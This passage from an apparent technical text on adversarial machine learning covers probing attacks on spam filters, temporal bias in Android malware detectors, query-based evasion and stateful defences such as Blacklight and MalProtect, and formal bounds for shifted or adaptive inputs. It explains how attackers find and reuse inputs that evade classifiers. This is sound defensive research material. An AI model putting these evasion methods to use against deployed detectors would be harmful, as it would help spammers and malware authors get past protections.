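|---|---|---|
| Words chosen from public texts | 112 words, no tests | 149 words, no tests |
| Quick search using the filter's answers | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
| Thorough search | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

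For the first row, Lowd and Meek picked words that were common in ordinary English or news articles but rare in a public archive of spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because so much spam already contained them.

The tests are more worthwhile when more people share the filter. For a mailing of 10 million messages, 70,000 tests add less than 1% to the total. Lowd and Meek note that even 10,000 tests might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming's attack was impractical because it targeted one person's filter, but a large e-mail provider is a more attractive target.

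The comparison between the filters is relevant to the dispute between Gilmer and colleagues and Goodfellow about whether fewer errors make a model more secure. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking. A spammer without feedback also had to add more words to get past it than to get past naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test messages against it needed far fewer. This was because the filter had given some words very large weights, and the spammer could find those words by testing. Test error therefore did not show which filter was safer against probing.

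Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), treated probing as a mathematical problem. An attacker wants to get one message past the filter with close to the fewest possible word changes, using a feasible number of tests. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that he can do this with at most twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of words. In simulations on the Hotmail data, more than half of the searches ended within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. With the 1,000 most common English words, the median search took 25,000 tests against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search failed to start.

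Retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. In a separate test, adding up to 100 words from the thorough search to each message made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters returned to within about 1% of their original performance or better, but the attack still used words from the same list. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

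Retraining also lets spammers influence what the filter learns. Graham-Cumming tested a filter that automatically retrained on its own decisions by sending it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. These messages diluted the word counts, and the share of ordinary spam the filter caught fell from 99.8% to under 97%. He again considered the attack impractical, because it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered.

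### Malware detectors tested in order of time

Malware changes too, but many researchers tested detectors as if it didn't. A common method is *ten-fold cross-validation*, in which researchers divide the data at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the apps span several years, the detector trains on some malware that is newer than the apps it is tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the results.

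Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. About 10% were malicious, which is within the range of estimates for Android apps overall (6% to 18.8%). An app counted as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, and as legitimate if none did. The researchers tested two well-known detectors from the research literature, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They report the *F1 score*, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that scores 58% on both has an F1 of 0.58.

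| How they split the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in ten folds | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and legitimate apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles actual use. Under the random split, the test apps are not independent of the training apps, because malware comes in families of closely related programs and the split usually puts members of each family in both sets. The near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 had a similar but much smaller effect. The test apps also come from a different distribution than the apps a detector meets after release, which include new families and use new features of the operating system. Some of the drop may come from having less training data, since the random split trained each detector on nine tenths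 of three years' apps and the last split on only one year's.

The proportion of malware in the test also matters. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the apps in chronological order, so the unrealistic proportion hid nearly all of the decline in performance over time. A detector that flags every app would score 0.95 on that test, because 90% of its alarms would be right and it would miss no malware. With 10% malware, it would score 0.18.

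These mistakes are part of a wider pattern. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues define *sampling bias* as collected data not representing the true distribution of the security problem. They say that sampling from this distribution is extremely difficult in many security applications and sometimes impossible, so researchers can often only reduce the bias. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists the other nine pitfalls that Arp and colleagues catalogued, including data snooping (letting a model learn from information it would not have in use), spurious correlations, laboratory-only tests and unrealistic threat models.

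Another mistake is to ignore the *base rate*, the share of inputs that are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, only about 9% of the files it flags will be malicious, even though both error rates are only 1%.

### Why drift and adaptation are hard to separate

The fall from 0.91 to 0.58 shows that past test scores overstated DREBIN's value against later malware, but not that anyone had tried to evade DREBIN. Pendlebury and colleagues trained their detectors afterwards on stored apps, so the apps' developers could not have tested anything against those copies. Malware developers may have been evading commercial antivirus programs that used similar signs to detect malware, or writing new malware for new phones. Legitimate apps were also changing over the same period. All of these changes lower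 the score in the same way.

A detector in use could therefore decline faster than these figures suggest, because attackers could react to its answers. To measure the effect of their reaction separately, a company would need to run two equally good detectors on similar files and let attackers test only one. A faster decline in the detector attackers could test would be evidence that they had adapted to it, while an equal decline in both would probably be due to general change in the files.

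The dataset's labels were also imperfect, because malware that fooled every antivirus program counted as legitimate. A detector that correctly flagged it would have been marked wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues reduced the problem by excluding the newest apps, since antivirus verdicts tend to settle after about a year. They also left out apps with one to three antivirus alarms, about 13% of the larger collection they drew from. These may include some of the hardest apps to classify, and an attacker would want his malware to be among them.

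If new malware appears for reasons unrelated to the detector, retraining on recent examples should recover much of the lost performance until the next change. If attackers are responding to the detector, they can respond to each retrained version too, as in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time, but this result doesn't show which kind of change is responsible.

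### Attacks that need no machine learning

Case reports sometimes show more directly what attackers do, and Gilmer and colleagues collected several. To evade software that looks for copies, illegal streamers of pay-per-view boxing crop the picture and film a television screen, and other pirates have hidden films inside 360-degree videos. Spammers have put their text into images designed from scratch to avoid detection. None of these attackers had to keep their changes small, and Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real product whose attackers would have to.

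Gilmer and colleagues also searched Twitter for people who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users had succeeded with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, apparently without expertise in machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues compare the plainer pictures to the test set attack, because the users had only photographed an ordinary object that the app misclassified.

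The comparison is apt, but these examples are weak evidence about security. People post funny failures and not correct answers, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these posts. The users were also playing and had nothing to gain from sending the same granola bar 10,000 times, so the examples show that errors were easy to find but not that anyone exploited them repeatedly.

Gilmer and colleagues' best-known argument concerns the stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues had shown that a few stickers could make a classifier misread one, but designing the stickers took skill and access to the model. An attacker can knock the sign over without either, which works on every model, in any light and from any angle, and people already do it. An attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign. Since signs also blow down in the wind, Gilmer and colleagues conclude that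 designers of self-driving cars have to make the cars safe even when a sign is missing or misread.

They make the same point about other supposed threats. A driver could alter his number plate to fool a traffic camera's software, but a person may review the photograph, so he would do better to hide the plate from people too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment sooner if the picture of the cheque didn't show that amount. In each case, fooling the model is only one step towards what the attacker wants, and other methods are often easier.

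This argument is strongest when the attacker doesn't care who notices. The next driver who knows the junction will notice a fallen stop sign, and somebody will put it back up, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay there for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and can last longer, but they regard this as an advantage, not a requirement. The argument would also be weaker if software made the subtle attack as easy as the crude one, because an attacker would then have less reason to prefer the crude one.

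Companies can still use an imperfect malware detector. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical detectors assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them. They may use one to catch known families of malware from unsophisticated attackers, or to send suspicious files to the right expert. A detector that scores well on ordinary malware is useful for these tasks. As a model for research on defences, Gilmer and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sculley and colleagues, who noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words and built a filter to withstand that trick.

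### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many laboratory attacks use a model's gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues challenged the relevance of this work in their position paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

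*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that real attackers don't have access to the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, and that its operators don't design it to answer outsiders' queries. The measurements the detector relies on also constrain one another, so an attacker can't adjust each of them freely. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly, without knowledge of the model or queries to it. Early spammers did much the same when they added random words to their messages.

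The lack of known gradient-based attacks is still weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. An attacker can compute gradients on their own copy of the model, as Biggio and colleagues did with malicious PDFs, and send only the finished file. The company that receives the file sees an unusual input but not how the attacker made it. If the file evades detection, the company may not notice anything.

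The test set attack, Graham-Cumming's 10,000 messages, and Lowd and Meek's searches all work without gradients, so a company that never faces a gradient attack could still be exposed to any of them. Wittel and Wu noted that a spammer wants an attack he can repeat. He has one if the filter doesn't retrain on the message that got through, or if retraining fails to stop it.

### What the public record leaves out

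MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed its case studies, along with well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. The review found several problems with calling these attacks "real-world". Some would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In other cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, which proves that the attack is possible but not that anyone else would want to carry it out. Counting the entries in such a catalogue would therefore give a poor estimate of how often criminals attack these systems.

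Published records probably also miss many real attacks. A fraudster whose method works has reason to keep it secret, and the victim may attribute the loss to an ordinary error. Companies choose which incidents to publish, and may prefer attacks they stopped to those that would embarrass them or help other attackers. The number of published cases can rise because attacks become more common, companies look harder for them, or companies become more willing to disclose them.

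Researchers can also ask the people who run the systems, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) did. Practitioners can describe how much access outsiders have and which attacks worry them, including some that never reach the press. But they can report only the attacks they noticed, and worrying about an attack doesn't mean they have observed one. If few people in a survey report an attack, attacks may be rare, or few companies may be able to detect them.

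Repeated probing is especially hard to observe from outside, because a successful input looks the same whether it was the attacker's first attempt or ten-thousandth. Only the system's operator receives the failed attempts, and it can connect them only if it stores past queries and can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

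## Defences and guarantees that do not assume i.i.d. inputs

A company that stores the queries its model receives can use them both to investigate attacks and to stop them. It can compare each new query with earlier ones and change the model's answer, so that an input that worked once doesn't work again. Several research groups have built such defences since 2019. Theorists have also proved guarantees for inputs that are not i.i.d., but each guarantee requires an extra condition, such as letting the model abstain or giving it the correct label after every answer.

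### Models that change in use

In his 2019 agenda, Goodfellow argued that a deployed model has to keep changing during use, so that an attacker who finds a mistake can't count on the model repeating it. Making the model a moving target in this way has precedents in conventional computer security.

His example is the *memorisation defence*, in which the model stores every input and abstains when one is repeated. Without this defence, the test set attack makes the CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate wrong on about 99.5% of 10,000 inputs. With it, an attacker who finds a mistake and keeps resending it gets one wrong answer, then only abstentions. If the attacker keeps sending new images instead, he gets about 200 wrong answers, as honest users would. No mix of the two strategies can raise the expected share of wrong answers above r.

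No fixed model, deterministic or random, can match this unless r is zero or too small for the attacker to find a mistake in time. The memorisation defence achieves it without lowering r. The model abstains on many of the attacker's inputs, but this does no harm in, for example, a spam filter that treats an abstention as spam. If the model can't abstain, it can answer repeated inputs with a class chosen at random. A targeted attacker on CIFAR-10 then gets the class he wants 10% of the time. This doesn't help against an untargeted attacker, because a random answer is wrong 90% of the time.

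Goodfellow offers the defence as a demonstration and calls it impractical. Honest users also repeat inputs, so if one legitimate e-mail goes to two people and both query the filter, the second gets an abstention. Standard benchmarks would not reveal this problem, because they contain almost no exact repeats. An attacker can also add a little noise to an input so that it no longer matches the stored copy. The defender can reject near matches too, but will then reject more honest inputs.

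A white-box attacker can reach an error rate of 100% without repeating an input. He can use his own copy of the model to find 10,000 different images that it misclassifies, then send each once. At an r of 2%, he would have to test about 500,000 ordinary images to find that many, or fewer if he altered them. Goodfellow hopes a better defence could change unpredictably enough to make such an attacker's knowledge out of date. The existing defence also doesn't stop a propagandist who needs a detector to pass only one fake image.

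Goodfellow doubts that changing the model alone will be enough. He suspects that a secure system needs several parts, and that adding one may bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. If he is right, an experiment that finds no benefit from one part alone is weak evidence against using that part.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A *stateful defence* stores past queries and compares each new one with them, usually by similarity. Researchers designed most of these defences to stop a step-by-step search rather than the test set attack. In this search, an attacker who sees only a model's answers builds a small alteration by sending thousands of slightly different versions of an image and keeping the changes that help. These versions resemble one another far more than ordinary users' queries do, so the defender can look for groups of similar queries instead of signs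 of tampering in a single image.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a neural network to convert each image into 256 numbers, so that shifted, rotated or brightened copies of an image end up close together. For each new query, their system finds the account's 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the system cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the training images if they all arrived as queries in random order.

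Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would need. Two existing attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier always succeeded, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms for each altered image, and the attacker would have needed about that many accounts. The most effective attack they devised against their own system set off 97. An attacker who somehow knew which queries would set off an alarm could use a single account and wait for his stored queries to expire. But if the provider kept queries for 100 hours, producing one altered image would take him more than a year.

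Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not stop an attacker who will accept any error. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so he would need about 13 random images to find a mistake, and those images would not resemble one another. The system can raise an alarm only after 50 similar queries, which would limit him to roughly 50 uses of that mistake from each account.

The system also can't detect an image that an attacker prepared entirely on another model. To cover this case, the researchers added a form of adversarial training, which cut the success rate of one such attack from 73.8% to 14.4%. The training also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so an attacker looking for an unaltered image that the model gets wrong would need about 7 tries instead of 13.

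An attacker who loses one account can continue from another, where he has no history. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each query with those of all users. Comparing whole images would be too slow, since checking one ImageNet picture against a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint, in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values to coarse steps, which removes very small changes.
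2. It slides a window of 20 or 50 values along the image, one value at a time.
3. It converts the contents of each window into a number, using a one-way function and a secret value that the attacker doesn't know.
4. It sorts these numbers and keeps the top 50.

A small alteration affects only some of the windows, so most of the 50 numbers stay the same. If more than 25 of them match any stored fingerprint, Blacklight rejects the query.

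Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to refuse queries instead of banning accounts because attackers with many accounts can continue after a ban, and because an honest user then loses only one answer to a false alarm. They tested five attacks on four image datasets. Blacklight detected every attack, in most cases within 2 to 7 queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-alarm rate on test images was below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' system flagged fewer than 2% of the attackers' queries. Attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

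Blacklight should also limit the test set attack, since it works like a memorisation defence that tolerates small changes. It would refuse a misclassified input the second time an attacker sent it. But a provider can't store fingerprints forever. Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two, after which the same input would work once more.

### A stateful defence for malware detectors

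Similarity between successive inputs is a less reliable sign of an attack on a malware detector. The detector usually receives a list of features that are either present or absent, such as the system functions a program calls, so an attacker can't change them by tiny amounts. But the attacker can add many harmless features at once, which makes successive versions of the program look very different.

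*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several warning signs. It measures how close a new query is to stored queries, how many features it shares with them, and whether it has an unusual number of features. It also passes the query through an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary programs, so it rebuilds unusual ones badly. A small model combines the scores to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts one, MalProtect returns "malware", which the attacker can't tell from an ordinary failed attempt.

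In tests on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs, attackers who saw only the detector's answers evaded detectors without a stateful defence more than 70% of the time on average. They still evaded earlier stateful defences over 60% of the time in most cases, but their peak evasion rate against MalProtect was about 18%. That peak rose to about 20% for attackers who also had the detector's training data. The autoencoder's score influenced MalProtect's decisions the most, while similarity had less influence.

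The comparison probably favours MalProtect. Its designers ran the tests, and they had to adapt the earlier defences from other tasks and leave out techniques that don't work on malware features. They also balanced each dataset so that half the programs were malicious, a much higher share than most detectors receive. But their explanation for the gap is plausible, because a defence that only checks for similar queries will miss an attacker who makes large changes between them.

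### False alarms and shared histories

A defender can catch more attacks by treating more distant queries as matches, but this also catches more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on this trade-off. In their simplest model, each value in an honest image lies near a whole number. The defence rounds all the values and flags a query if they match those of an earlier one. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to every value. If q is the probability that this noise changes the rounded version of an image whose values are exactly whole numbers, then

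detection rate ≤ 1 − q · (1 − false-alarm rate).

For an image with a single value and β = 0.5, q is about 32%. The defence can then detect at most 68% of attack queries with no false alarms, or at most 71% with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

For an image with d values, Hooda and colleagues replace q with (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ, the probability that the noise changes every rounded value. The bound is valid but very loose, because changing one value is enough to escape detection. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at β = 0.2 the noise is almost certain to change at least one, so the detection rate in this model can't be noticeably higher than the false-alarm rate. Blacklight avoids this problem by requiring only about half of a fingerprint to match.

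Hooda and colleagues also tested Blacklight and another fingerprinting defence on up to a million images from each of two collections. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened when the attacker spread queries further apart.

Even a low false-alarm rate can harm honest users if the penalty is severe. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries and cancels the account each time, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of losing their account. Pooling all users' queries, as Blacklight and MalProtect do, deals with attackers who switch accounts but gives each honest query more chances to match an unrelated one. If two unrelated queries have a one in ten million chance of matching, about 0.1% of honest queries will set off an alarm when 10,000 queries are stored, and about 9.5% will when a million are stored.

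Honest users' inputs are not i.i.d. in practice. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, a software company may scan every new version of the same program, and many people may check the same popular picture on the same day. Researchers usually measure false alarms on images drawn at random from a dataset, as if honest users sent i.i.d. inputs, so the published rates are a poor guide to false alarms in services with this kind of traffic.

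Attackers who adapt their queries to the defence have also weakened several of these systems, including Blacklight. In response, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed *Query Provenance Analysis*, which judges whole sequences of queries instead of single matches. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones. An attacker typically sends a cluster of queries around one image, then another a short distance away, so the links form a tree, while honest queries stay scattered. The researchers assumed that attackers can switch accounts almost freely. They report a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, and a success rate of about 4% for an adaptive attack that usually beat earlier defences.

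*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) uses the dependence between queries more directly. The method first finds groups of similar queries, then examines how the model's class probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a pattern over time. The researchers expect no such pattern in benign video frames, however similar the frames are. They report that the system detected every attack sequence, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another recent defence.

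This is a large improvement, but 6% is still too high for a service that blocks users automatically. The assumption about video is also doubtful. If somebody walks slowly towards a camera, the model's probabilities will probably change gradually from frame to frame, even when nobody is attacking it.

### Rate limits and human review

Goodfellow suggests using models that change and also limiting how many queries each user can send. Most legitimate users need few queries, while the test set attack needs about 1/r queries just to find a mistake. A limit also gives the owner time to correct a mistake before the attacker has exploited it many times.

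Suppose the owner corrects each mistake after the attacker has repeated it R times, and the attacker then has to search again. Each cycle takes 1/r + R inputs on average and produces 1 + R wrong answers. In the long run, the share of wrong answers is

(1 + R) / (1/r + R).

| Repeats before correction | Wrong answers, r = 2% | Wrong answers, r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2.2% |
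| 100 | 67% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 67% |

If the owner needs a day to correct a mistake, reducing the limit from 1,000 queries a day to 10 cuts the share of the attacker's queries that get wrong answers from 95% to 18%. Reducing r also helps far more than it does with a fixed model. If the owner corrects mistakes quickly, a tenfold reduction in r cuts the attacker's wrong answers by a factor of about eight. The calculation assumes that each correction leaves r unchanged and doesn't introduce new mistakes, which engineers can't guarantee when they update a model.

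An attacker can get around rate limits, like bans, by using more accounts. If each account is limited to 10 queries a day, an attacker with 100 accounts can send 1,000. Rate limits work best where accounts are expensive or tied to real people. They do nothing against an attacker who uses their own copy of the model to search for inputs that fool it.

The memorisation defence can flag a repeated input as suspicious but cannot determine its correct label. Goodfellow therefore suggests obtaining the true labels of some of the inputs when a model detects suspicious activity, a form of *active learning*. In practice, this often means human review. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service with a million honest queries a day would send its reviewers 1,000 harmless items daily, in addition to any real attacks.

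### A bound for a changed distribution

None of these systems comes with a guarantee like the one Hoeffding's inequality provides for a test score. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for a model that engineers train on one distribution and use on another. Let r be the model's error rate on the old distribution D and r′ its error rate on the new one, D′. Then

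r′ ≤ r + ½d + λ.

The term ½d measures the distance between the distributions. It is the largest amount by which the probability that two predictors disagree can change between D and D′, across all pairs of predictors of the type the engineers are considering. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on D and D′ that any single predictor of this type has.

To prove the bound, let h be the model and h* the predictor with the lowest combined error on D and D′. On D′, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most ½d higher on D′ than on D. On D, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on D′ is therefore at most r + ½d + λ, where r is the error of h on D and λ is the combined error of h*.

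For the supermarket model that fails only on mesh bags, r is 2%. If the share of mesh bags rises to 6% at Christmas and nothing else changes, no probability changes by more than 4 percentage points. If some predictor of the same type would get everything right, λ is zero and r′ is at most 2% + 4% = 6%, which is exactly the new error rate. If every shopper uses a mesh bag, ½d is 98 points and the bound is 100%. The test set attack also drives the error rate to 100%, so no valid bound could be lower.

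Even for ordinary changes, the guarantee depends on knowing the new distribution. Engineers can estimate ½d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. But they can't estimate λ without labels from the new distribution, and if they had enough of those, they could measure r′ directly. Recht and colleagues' best classifier for telling old CIFAR-10 images from new ones was 53.1% accurate, which corresponds to a difference of about 6 points. The VGG network's error rose by 8 points, so either λ was above zero or the classifier had missed part of the difference.

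### Arbitrary inputs, with abstention

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that test inputs resemble the training examples. The training examples are still i.i.d. draws from one distribution, but an attacker with full knowledge of the system may choose the test inputs in any way, including by repeating one of them. To compensate, the model may abstain, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any of them.

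The algorithm first trains a model h on the labelled training examples. It then looks for another model of the same type that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains on the test inputs where the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no such model.

This works because the researchers assume that the correct labelling is one of the predictors the algorithm considers. The correct labelling agrees with h on the training examples, since h has learned their labels. If h were wrong on many of the test inputs it still answers, the correct labelling would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. At the supermarket, suppose the training photographs contain no mesh bags and a shopper fills the test batch with photographs of fruit in mesh bags. If some predictor fits all the training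 photographs but labels the bagged fruit differently from h, the algorithm abstains on those photographs.

The theorem limits both the share of test inputs that the model answers wrongly and the share of ordinary inputs from D on which it abstains. With n training examples and n test inputs, each share is at most about √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different labellings a type of predictor can produce. Halving both limits therefore takes about four times as much data.

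For large neural networks, d is so high that the bound is of little practical use, and no known method can search reliably through all the networks that fit the training data. Many services also have to answer each query as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. The limit on abstentions covers only inputs from D, so the model may refuse everything from honest customers whose purchases have changed. The theorem limits the share of wrong answers, so a malware author who needs to get only one file through may still succeed.

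### Learning from labels after every round

*Online learning* does not require inputs to come from a distribution or the learner to abstain. In each round, the learner receives an input, gives an answer, and then sees the correct label. An attacker can choose each input based on all the learner's earlier answers. The learner draws on a fixed collection of N predictors, and the theory compares its errors with those of the best predictor over the whole sequence.

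A standard method gives every predictor a weight of 1. In each round, the learner picks a predictor at random, in proportion to the weights, and gives that predictor's answer. When the label arrives, the learner multiplies the weight of every predictor that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove a bound for this type of method. If L is the learner's expected number of errors over T rounds and L* is the number made by the best predictor, then

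L ≤ L* + (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at N. If the learner's probability of error in a round is p, that round multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), by the same inequality that gave e^(λ²/8) in the proof of Hoeffding's bound. After T rounds, the total is at most N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best predictor, e^(−ηL*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the result. No step multiplies probabilities from different rounds as if they were independent, so the result holds for any sequence of inputs. The only requirement is that the attacker chooses each input before the learner makes its random choice for that round.

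Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the last two terms equal, and they add up to √(T ln N / 2). With N = 1,000 predictors and T = 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.074 and the sum is about 186, so the learner makes at most about 186 more errors than the best predictor, on average over its own random choices. If the best predictor is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 200 errors and the learner makes at most about 386 on average, or 3.9%.

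This method can withstand the test set attack. Suppose an attacker finds an input that 999 of the 1,000 predictors get wrong and sends it in every round. Each repeat reduces the weight of those 999 by about 7%. After about 93 rounds, the one correct predictor has half the total weight, and soon afterwards it has nearly all. The learner makes about 93 errors in 10,000 rounds, while a fixed model that got this input wrong would make 10,000.

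The guarantee limits the learner's errors only relative to those of the best predictor. If all 1,000 predictors get the repeated input wrong, the best of them makes 10,000 errors and so does the learner. If the best predictor is wrong 40% of the time, the learner can make 4,186 errors and still meet the guarantee. An attacker who can find inputs that fool every predictor in the collection, as transferred adversarial examples often do, can make L*, the best predictor's number of errors, very high.

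The theorem also requires a correct label after every round. Advertisers nearly have this, because they soon see whether a user clicks. A company that scans files for malware may not learn whether a file was malicious until months later, and a forged picture that nobody questions may never get a correct label. If users supply the labels, an attacker can supply false ones, and the theorem then compares the learner with the predictor that best fits those false labels.

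### Dependent inputs in other algorithms

Inputs can also depend on earlier outputs outside machine learning. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys this problem in programs that summarise streams of data too large to store. For example, an internet provider might estimate traffic statistics from a small random summary, called a *sketch*, and reroute traffic when the estimate looks suspicious. The rerouting, and any attacker's reaction to it, then change the data that arrives next.

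One well-known sketch estimates the length of a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ might be the amount of traffic from address i. The program gives each address a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and stores only the sum of sᵢxᵢ. The square of this sum is an unbiased estimate of the squared length, because

E[ (∑ sᵢxᵢ)² ] = ∑ xᵢ² + ∑ over i ≠ j of xᵢxⱼ · E[sᵢsⱼ],

and each E[sᵢsⱼ] is zero if the signs are independent of one another and of x. If somebody learns the signs and sets each xᵢ equal to sᵢ, the sum is n and the estimate is n², although the true squared length is n. With 1,000 addresses, the program reports a million instead of 1,000.

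Random sampling can fail in the same way. Suppose a program keeps each number it receives with 1% probability, and the sender can see which ones it keeps. He makes each new number larger than all those kept so far and smaller than all those discarded, so every kept number is smaller than every discarded one. After 10,000 numbers, the sample contains roughly the 100 smallest, and its median is about the 50th smallest number instead of the 5,000th.

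Theorists have fixed some of these problems using little extra memory. If the data can only grow, an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of two rarely needs to change. A length between 1 and a million can double only about 20 times. The program can therefore keep about 20 independent sketches, publish a new estimate only when the length has roughly doubled, and then switch to an unused sketch. By the time an attacker learns anything about a sketch's random signs, the program has stopped using it. This method, called *sketch switching*, is a moving-target defence like the one Goodfellow proposed, but with a proof. Another approach hides the program's random choices using *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal.

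The repairs need much more memory if the data can shrink as well as grow, because the estimate may then have to change very often. The best known algorithms for long streams of this kind use linear sketches. Woodruff and Zhou report that any linear sketch needs memory that grows as a power of n to handle adaptive inputs, while sketches for non-adaptive inputs need only a power of log n. If the attacker can also see the program's internal state, estimating a vector's length generally takes memory proportional to n, although cryptography helps against attackers with limited computing power.

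These failures can also occur without an attacker. An optimisation program may call the same randomised routine thousands of times and compute each input from the previous outputs. Each call looks harmless, but the inputs gradually come to depend on the routine's random choices, and the usual guarantee no longer applies.
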